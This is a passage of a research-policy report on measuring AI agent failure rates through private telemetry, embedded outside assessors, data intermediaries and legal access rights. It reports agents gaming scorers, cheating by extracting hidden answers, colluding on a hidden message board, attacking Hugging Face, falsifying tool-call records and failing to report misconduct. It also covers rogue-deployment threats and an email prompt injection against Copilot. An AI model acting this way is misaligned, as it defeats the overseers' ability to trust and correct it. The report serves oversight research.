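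The telemetry doesn't show whether anyone wanted the deletion. TinyFish, in a commentary on the standard, points out that the standard identifies the agent and its version but not who authorized the agent to act or within what limits. TrueFoundry adds that the records exist only if the software produces them, and that they don't reveal a model's private reasoning. To count unrequested deletions, the agent's software would need to save a list of the files before and after the session, and a model would need to compare any deletions with the user's instructions.

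### Errors that the noise doesn't cover

A model that makes this comparison is a detector, and its mistakes cause errors in the count. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested a detector that runs alongside the agent and takes less than a thousandth of a second per step to collect its data. At the same rate of false alarms, it caught 57% of failures in one setting and 38% in another. Most of the gap came from differences in how long the agent kept working after something went wrong, because a longer record gave the detector more evidence. A harmful deletion would therefore be harder to detect if the agent stopped right after it.

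Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 99.9% checks the million sessions. It would flag 57 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 harmless sessions. The published total would be about 1,057, plus or minus 1.4 from the privacy noise. It would look precise but be more than ten times the true number of failures.

A small audit could correct most of this. If auditors read a random 400 of the flagged sessions and confirmed 22 failures, they would estimate about 58 real failures among all the flagged sessions, give or take 19. Dividing by the sensitivity of 57%, which they would have to measure separately, would give about 102 failures in total. But somebody would have to read those 400 logs, which the telemetry was supposed to avoid. The software could ask users for permission when it flags a session, but relying on consent could bias the audit.

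Telemetry also can't count a failure that nobody has thought of. Before researchers found OpenAI's agents posting on a German wiki, probably no one would have written a rule to detect it. With randomized answers or Prio, the device sends only the answer to a fixed question, so nobody can ask a new question about the data already sent. But with the hardware system, Google can change the model's question while the encrypted uploads still exist and their policy allows another use. Public logs and incident lists could help identify failures to ask about.

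### How questions and heavy users add noise

Every additional count from the same sessions uses more of the privacy budget, because the epsilons add up. Twenty counts with an epsilon of 1 each have a total epsilon of 20. To keep the total at 1, each count would need an epsilon of 0.05, and its standard error would rise from 1.4 to 28. With 100 counts, the standard error would be 141, and the noise would again hide the 100 failures.

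Some breakdowns add no privacy loss. If each session uses only one model, separate counts for ten models cover different sessions, so each count can have the full epsilon of 1. By the same reasoning, a company could publish a new count every week without weakening the guarantee for any single session. But a developer who used the agent every week would build up a total epsilon of 52 in a year.

The privacy budget is harder to track for agents because they take many steps. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) treats tracking it across a whole session as an open problem. If software sent a separate report after each of 25 tool calls, with an epsilon of 1 each time, the session's total epsilon could reach 25. Sending one report at the end of the session avoids this.

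Protecting all of a user's sessions together takes more noise, because the noise must hide the most that any one user could add to the total. If one user could report 200 failures, the standard error at an epsilon of 1 would be about 283. Capping each user at five failures would reduce it to about 7, but the total would leave out some of the worst-affected users' failures. In the SWE-chat logs, for example, one developer's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which agents bypassed checks. The company could instead count how many users had at least one failure. The standard error would then be 1.4 again, but the result would be a rate per user instead of per session.

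### Whether a company could alter its own count

Most work on private telemetry aims to protect users from the company that collects the data. Someone measuring a company's failure rate also has to worry that the company will lower the count. The draft standard for secure aggregation keeps answers private if one of the two servers is honest, but the total is only guaranteed to be right if both are. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that either server can change the result by any amount. The servers can check that a device's answer is a 0 or a 1, but not that it is true, and the company may have written the software that produces the answer.

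Attestation lets outsiders verify which program counted the failures. In Google's system, however, the policy they can inspect doesn't have to include the question given to the model. Cheu and colleagues leave it out deliberately, since the privacy guarantee holds whatever the model is asked. But a failure rate depends on the question. A company could run the approved program and ask about "catastrophic" deletions instead of unrequested ones. For an attested failure count, the company would need to fix and publish in advance the question, the model and the rule for choosing sessions.

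Even then, attestation can't show that every session reached the program. Outsiders could test this by replaying sessions with known failures through ordinary copies of the agent's software. If they submitted 1,000 such sessions and the detector's sensitivity was 57%, the total should rise by about 570, far more than noise or chance would explain. A rival could use the same method to inflate the company's failure rate, so the system would need to limit how many reports each user can send. The testers' accounts would also have to be unrecognizable to the company, or it could count their failures and omit everyone else's.

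## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company under agreed rules of access and publication. Researchers who receive only a count from a company have to trust that it counted the right thing in the right sessions. An embedded assessor can open the flagged sessions, see which ones really failed, and ask an engineer why some logs are missing. The logs also stay on the company's computers, which avoids much of the risk of copying them.

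So far, outside evaluators have mainly examined training, testing and the companies' internal use of agents. Failure rates measured in those settings may not apply to customers' use of agents.

### From interviews to transcripts

In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and see their full written reasoning, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI.

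METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but couldn't have made it very resistant to the companies' countermeasures. METR relied largely on the companies for information about how often the agents had actually misbehaved at work.

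A test in June showed how much an evaluation can depend on reading the transcripts. METR was estimating the length of software task, in hours of human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated, which nobody could have discovered from the scores alone. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

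Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need to be inside the company well before a model's release. Apollo points out that a model can do serious damage during internal deployment, before any outsider has tested the finished version. The risk also depends on company procedures that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether monitors cover every internal use. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

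Outside evaluators got their first big opportunity to work inside an AI company after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees "employee-like" access, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

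OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

### Which logs the assessors can read

The arrangements differ widely in which logs they cover and who chooses them:

| Assessor | Logs covered | Who chooses them | Length | Payment from the company | What the company can hold back |
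|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at four companies | None listed | The companies chose what to share | One month | None | Non-public details; any company could leave silently |
| METR and Redwood, on the Hugging Face attack | Testing | OpenAI, partly at METR's request | Six days | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | Non-public details |
| METR, at Anthropic | Employee-like access | METR, within that access | Ongoing | None | Confidential details, but not a whole report |
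| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Training, testing and internal deployment | OpenAI selects the material | Four months | Unclear | Confidential details; some of what employees say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Training and testing, from one training run | METR, within that run | Unclear | None | Confidential details |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Training and testing | OpenAI | Six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Non-public details; all results on internal-only models |

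METR's standard policy is to refuse payment for these assessments, though it accepts free use of models. OpenAI can ask its four assessors to delay publication. Goodfire is not in the table because it mainly analyzes what happens inside models rather than reading logs.

None of the OpenAI agreements lists customers' logs. METR's access at Anthropic might go further, but even Anthropic's staff can't freely read customers' conversations, and an assessor with an employee's rights would presumably have the same limits. No assessor is publicly known to have sampled customers' sessions.

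### What the Hugging Face transcripts showed

OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and full written reasoning.

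OpenAI had already described the message board in a talk on August 5. METR's investigation then added details about how the agents communicated, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Most usefully, it addressed why the agents cheated. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and the attack on Hugging Face resulted from that search.

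METR used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as seeking a solution or other agents' attempts. When it had to assign each agent one main motive, it classified about 60% as trying to understand the scoring and 30% as seeking solutions or other attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, locking away only the answers would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

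Full records also let researchers count what agents didn't do. Many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Yet a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none tried. A list of incidents would have recorded one attack but not the agents' failure to report it.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the record of some tool calls. The changes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The agents often discussed these experiments openly in their reasoning, which is a good argument for giving assessors the reasoning as well as the tool calls.

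The share of agents counted as wanting to tamper with their records depends on the definition. The classifier found at least 20% under a strict reading and around 50% under looser criteria, which included some other ways of interfering with the scoring. If OpenAI had reported only a percentage, readers wouldn't have known how much the definition mattered. METR could see both the definitions and the transcripts behind them.

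### How the sample changed during the visit

At first, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is a sensible way to investigate an attack, but its results can't show what share of agents took part, because it picked out the ones that did.

METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back. On the third visit, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. Some of these transcripts were also in the first set. METR could then look at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% had quickly joined in.

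METR also checked whether OpenAI had left much out of the transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent action that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. The check is valuable because a company could hide transcripts more easily than it could hide both the transcripts and every message its agents had sent.

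These numbers don't give a base rate for agents in general. METR says OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents on ExploitGym tasks. The share that used the message board would be about 6% if there were 20,000 agents, but only 1.3% if there were 90,000. The agents also recruited one another, so their decisions were far from independent. 1,300 transcripts from the same week provide little more evidence about how often such episodes happen than a single observation would.

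The agreement excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. Agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and some broke into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigation covered neither. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own 37-page report covers the events before and after the attack, while the outside evaluators' 91-page report concentrates on the days they were allowed to study.

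The two reports support each other less than they might seem to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm its claims.

### Who really reads the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three people couldn't have read them in six days, so the evaluators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The evaluators used the model for free, but that use was worth about $300 per transcript. At that price, reading a million equally long sessions would cost about $300 million, so a large study would need a cheaper detector to screen them first.

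The model made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change with an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem.

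GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but METR isn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

When embedded assessors review logs, a model reads most of them and people check excerpts. Unlike the outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot, an assessor can open a transcript when a summary looks wrong, but only as often as time allows.

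### What assessors may publish

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the public version.

Anthropic's redactions went much further in an assessment published in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

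METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't judge whether METR drew the right conclusions, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Knowing a company's failure rate helps its rivals much less than knowing its research methods, so an evaluator could ask the company to agree in advance not to redact failure counts, the number of sessions or the definition of a failure.

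METR has also been able to publish criticism based on its access. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

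OpenAI's newer agreements have more detailed rules. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's summary of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A separate rule covers what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the monitoring system doesn't cover one internal tool, for example, Apollo would have to get OpenAI to confirm this or find evidence of the gap itself. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company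 against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the facts that outsiders are least likely to discover alone.

The strictest rule is in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about such models. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, so under these terms METR couldn't have published most of what it learned about them. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive a full version of Transluce's findings, so someone other than the company's managers will see them.

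### How independent the assessors are

An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs its permission to return. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't need OpenAI's fees, but other companies' logs are no substitute for OpenAI's.

For its report on the four companies, METR let each one withdraw silently at any point until the company approved the use of its non-public information. METR objected only to redactions it considered quite important, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. During the Hugging Face investigation, it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. METR says these considerations affected its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

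A company's undisclosed withdrawal could distort a published failure rate more than any single redaction. If five companies took part and the one with the worst record left, the average failure rate would fall, and readers wouldn't know that a company was missing. METR could avoid this by naming the participants at the start and reporting any withdrawal.

Companies have given up some formal control over what METR publishes. The four-company report didn't need the companies' approval, and Anthropic can't veto METR's reports under the October arrangement. By contrast, when METR published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI didn't use the review to change METR's conclusions, but it still warned readers not to treat the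 evaluation as robust oversight.

OpenAI's November agreements drew criticism because the company had promised more. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said independent evaluators would get employee-like access. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and colleagues in October, they urged the company in their letter to keep this promise. They wrote that they feared it would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the access is narrower than an employee's. Transluce says its terms are "not comparable" to employee-like access.

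In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees are the ones who tell evaluators what they have missed.

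OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

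The agreements give outsiders more access than most of them had a year ago, but they don't fulfill Altman's promise. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He welcomes the choice of assessors but calls the program a retreat. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

The right to describe the limits on their access is probably the most useful protection the assessors have won. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats OpenAI's agreement to this right as essential. Transluce will publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to let an assessor see one department's sessions, readers could then treat any failure rate as applying only to the other departments.

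### What failure rates this access could establish

Assessors can learn only a limited amount by reading sessions by hand. Six people working for four months, as Apollo's team will, could read about 3,600 sessions if each took an hour. If none contained a failure and the sessions were independent, the failure rate would probably be below one in 1,200. That would be a weak result for a company whose staff run thousands of sessions a day.

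A detector and a team of assessors could find failures much better together than separately. Suppose a company's staff run a million agent sessions, and agents delete something important without permission in 100 of them. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would flag 90 of the failures and about 1,000 harmless sessions. At 20 minutes per session, six assessors could read all of the roughly 1,090 in about eight working days.

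They would confirm 90 failures. They could measure the detector's sensitivity by planting 100 known failures in other logs and counting how many it flags. If it flagged 90 of them, they would estimate 100 real failures in the million sessions, with a margin of error of about 22%. The margin would be wider if the failures came mostly from a few employees, but assessors inside the company could see which sessions belonged to the same person and account for this. If their agreement allowed it, they could also ask the employee whether anyone had wanted the files deleted.

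METR's list of 44 incidents has no denominator, so it doesn't give a failure rate for internal deployment. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and METR come close to allowing an outside assessor to produce a checked rate. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use, but its first-stage access covers only the behaviors that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. METR can draw its own samples and look for failures that the monitors missed, but only in records from one training run. To produce the rate, an assessor would need both METR's freedom to sample and Apollo's access to internal deployment.

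The same method would work on customers' sessions if assessors could read them. Assessors would find it harder to tell which deletions were unwanted, because they couldn't ask the customer in person. Many customers' contracts would also have to change before assessors could read their logs.

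## Intermediaries and legal rights of access

Embedded assessors need a company's permission, and they usually see only that company's logs. A trusted intermediary, a body that is neither the log holder nor the researcher, could work with several companies at once. Legislators can also give researchers a right to data whether or not a company agrees. Neither approach has yet produced a failure rate for AI agents, but aviation and social media offer some experience of both.

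### What an intermediary can do

An intermediary can do up to four jobs, each of which removes a different conflict of interest:

| Job | Conflict it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the data | A company can't delete or edit logs after someone asks about them | The company may hand over incomplete logs |
| Vetting researchers | A company can't turn away its critics | The intermediary may favor famous universities |
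| Running researchers' code | A company can't block an analysis because it dislikes the result | The company may have prepared the data badly |
| Pooling rivals' figures | No company has to show its figures to a competitor | Each company may count failures differently |

One body doesn't have to do all four jobs. Storing agent logs from several companies in one place would create an attractive target for thieves, so it is probably safer to leave the logs where they are and give the intermediary the other jobs. An intermediary that depends on fees from the companies also has a reason not to offend them.

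### Confidential reports from pilots

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United Airlines told only its own staff what it had learned from an incident on one of its flights in October 1974. The incident foreshadowed a crash that December, when a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program the following May. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. Their union told the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. In 1976, the space agency NASA took over as the neutral recipient, and the program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

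A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within 10 days normally avoids a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA removes identifying details, publishes many of the reports in a database, and destroys the originals. Destroying them protects pilots better than a promise of secrecy would, because NASA can't hand over what it no longer has. Destroying the originals would suit agent logs less well, since nobody could later check whether a reported failure was real.

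NASA had received more than two million reports by the end of 2023. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*. But the FAA warns that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Someone has to notice a problem, know about the program, and decide to write in, and NASA doesn't investigate most reports. The number of reports rose from about 400 a month in the program's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching increase in the danger of flying.

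NASA also surveyed pilots about safety events. The National Academies found serious flaws in how the project collected and analyzed the answers and recommended against using the public data to estimate rates or trends.

A similar program for AI would give employees and customers a safer way to report agents' failures and might uncover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. But, like any system that relies on complaints, it would miss failures that nobody noticed.

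### Why flight recorders can give rates

Since 2007, US airlines have also pooled data from their flight recorders through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program. A recorder runs on every flight, whether or not the pilots notice a problem, so analysts can apply the same rule to every flight and calculate the number of problems per flight.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA, is the intermediary for ASIAS, a program for sharing aviation safety data. The airlines would not share sensitive data until rules for protecting and de-identifying it were in place, according to the FAA (2020). The program promises that nobody will use the data to punish anyone, that each airline still owns what it submits, and that no other participant can access it directly. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2013) reports that MITRE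 calculates the combined results under the direction of the program's board.

In return, each airline can compare its own record with an anonymous average, a good incentive that AI companies might value too. The program had fewer than a million flight records in 2007 and more than 31 million by 2020. By September 2020 it included 41 airlines, which the FAA says accounted for 99% of airline operations (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021). With so few airlines missing, volunteer bias is a much smaller problem than in collections of donated agent logs.

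MITRE can also combine flight recordings with radar tracks and pilots' written reports while removing details that identify the flight. An intermediary for agents could link a session to the user's later complaint in the same way.

### The collision that the pooled data missed

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, then examined how often airliners and helicopters had flown close to each other there. The counts below, from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), cover 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024.

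| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1 in 62 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 in 11,000 |

The rate varies almost 180-fold with the definition. Radar also doesn't show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping a safe distance, so many of the encounters in the top row may have been routine. Similarly, agent logs may not show whether someone had approved a deletion.

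Airline pilots filed only about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport. Radar data show that helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of airliners 5.6 times a month, or about 67 a year. The Army's system contained no near-miss reports from the area.

The pilots' reports were still useful because they described what was going wrong. In April 2024, a pilot reported a helicopter about 300 feet below the plane during a landing, said controllers had given no warning, and asked for better separation between helicopters and airplanes.

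ASIAS had access to the data on close encounters but wasn't actively monitoring them before the accident. Its analyses of collision risk combined all the traffic at each airport, so Reagan National did not stand out. The airport even looked better than average on one common measure, with aircraft there receiving 13.9 automatic instructions to avoid a collision per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide.

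A pooled failure rate for agents could hide a dangerous use in the same way. Suppose 1% of sessions involve live databases, and agents fail in 1% of those but in only 0.01% of all other sessions. The overall rate would be about 0.02%, and a researcher who saw only that figure could not tell that agents fail 100 times as often in sessions with live databases.

Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ASIAS's first and later estimates of close encounters conflicted, and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. The NTSB (2026) has since asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition and create a public database of encounters.

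ASIAS is also a poor model for giving outsiders access. Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB can request data only about specific airline accidents. To get the data and to publish them, it needs approval from the program's board, which includes industry representatives. In 2021, the FAA didn't give its own safety inspectors the program's national trends. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators in February 2026 that the FAA had denied investigators access to some reports, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026).

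Airlines may share this much data partly because few people can see it. If AI companies set up a similar body, they should agree at the start which failure rates it will publish, so that a company with a bad result can't veto publication.

### Social Science One and Facebook's missing users

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford launched Social Science One with Facebook in 2018 to give academics access to the company's data through an intermediary. The launch came soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. One group of academics signed confidentiality agreements, learned what data Facebook had, and helped choose what to release. A second group applied to use the data and could publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations provided the funding, so the researchers didn't depend on Facebook's money.

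The design removed several conflicts of interest, but Facebook still had to prepare the data. This took so long that in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The main dataset arrived in February 2020, almost two years after the launch. It covered about 38 million web links shared on Facebook and gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked or shared each one, broken down by details such as age, sex and country.

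Facebook added random noise to the counts to provide differential privacy. The noise hardly affected the totals for popular links, but it could be much larger than the count for a small group, such as women over 65 in one country who clicked on one link in a given month. Facebook told researchers how much noise it had added, so they could allow for it.

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't determine. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the dataset didn't match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Researchers hadn't known to allow for the error, so studies that used the US data to compare political and less political users may have been badly wrong.

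Social Science One vetted researchers but did not check how Facebook had built the dataset. An intermediary for agent logs could reduce the risk of receiving incomplete data by comparing the number of sessions it received with an independent record, such as the number of sessions the company billed customers for.

### Europe's right of access for researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data that a platform doesn't want to share. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. Article 40(4) covers data that aren't public, and a request works roughly like this:

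1. A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the law. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, and show how they will protect the data.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based decides whether the project needs the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU or what the platform is doing about it.
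3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.
4. The coordinator decides whether to change the request, and the platform then has to provide access on the approved terms.
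5. The researcher publishes the results free of charge.

The coordinator therefore vets researchers and, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains, acts as the intermediary between them and the platform. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, handles many of the requests because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The platform can't refuse a request just because the study might embarrass it, which is a big improvement on voluntary access.

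The process has started slowly. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 (Van Bael & Bellis, *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA*, 2025), and researchers could apply from October. By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Brandstätter reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained any data (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Some applications had already been rejected, including one that Goanta and Iamnitchi describe in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), where they also advise others on what to know before applying.

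Researchers have a separate right to access data that are public on a platform, and they don't need a coordinator's approval to use it. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* reports that in the first year of this right, researchers faced inconsistent forms, stalling by platforms, and poor-quality data. Deployment logs aren't public, so this right would rarely help anyone study agents.

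The 2025 list of designated services in *Regulating pressing systemic risks* includes no AI chatbot. Researchers can still ask about AI features built into the listed services, and some of the 49 applications do. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold for designation. But designating that feature as a search engine would probably not cover Codex or the agents that businesses build on OpenAI's API.

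A researcher would also have to show that agents' failures are a systemic risk. That might be easy for an agent that spreads illegal content to millions of people, but harder for one that occasionally deletes a company's files.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The EU's AI Act regulates AI more directly, but it gives officials rather than researchers access to information. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must record events automatically. Both the companies that provide these systems and those that use them must keep the logs for at least six months, and national authorities can request the logs from providers. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner if someone dies.

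The logging duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which power most agents. Since August 2025, their developers have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission gained the power to fine them for violations in August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property, but losing a year of customer exports might not qualify.

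California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of the largest models have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that broke into a website without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

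| Law | What companies must provide | Who receives it | Can researchers get logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Data that a coordinator has approved | Vetted researchers | Possibly, from designated services |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Incident reports, and logs on request | National authorities | No |
| AI Act, most capable models | Incident reports | EU AI Office | No |
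| California's SB 53 | Incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | No, but the state will publish yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports | State officials | No |

The reporting duties don't require a denominator, so even officials couldn't calculate a failure rate from these incident reports.

The reports may not explain much about individual failures either. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices described the problem but left out the details needed to establish why the agent obeyed the email. They propose putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller logs on request. Legislators could extend this access to researchers by letting a body like the Digital Services Coordinators approve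 their requests, including requests for samples of ordinary sessions.

### Attempts to build an intermediary for AI

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has built tools for analyzing data remotely. The data's owner gives the researcher invented records in the same format as the real ones. The researcher uses these to write and test code, then submits it. The owner checks the code, runs it on the real data, and returns only the result. OpenMined has tried this with outside researchers studying recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

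Letting researchers submit code to run on agent logs would be more flexible than the questions that Anthropic ran for outside researchers. For example, a researcher could write code that resamples whole users without learning which sessions came from whom. But if the company decides which code to approve, it can reject an analysis that might embarrass it. An intermediary should decide instead, and the company should be able to object only on privacy or security grounds.

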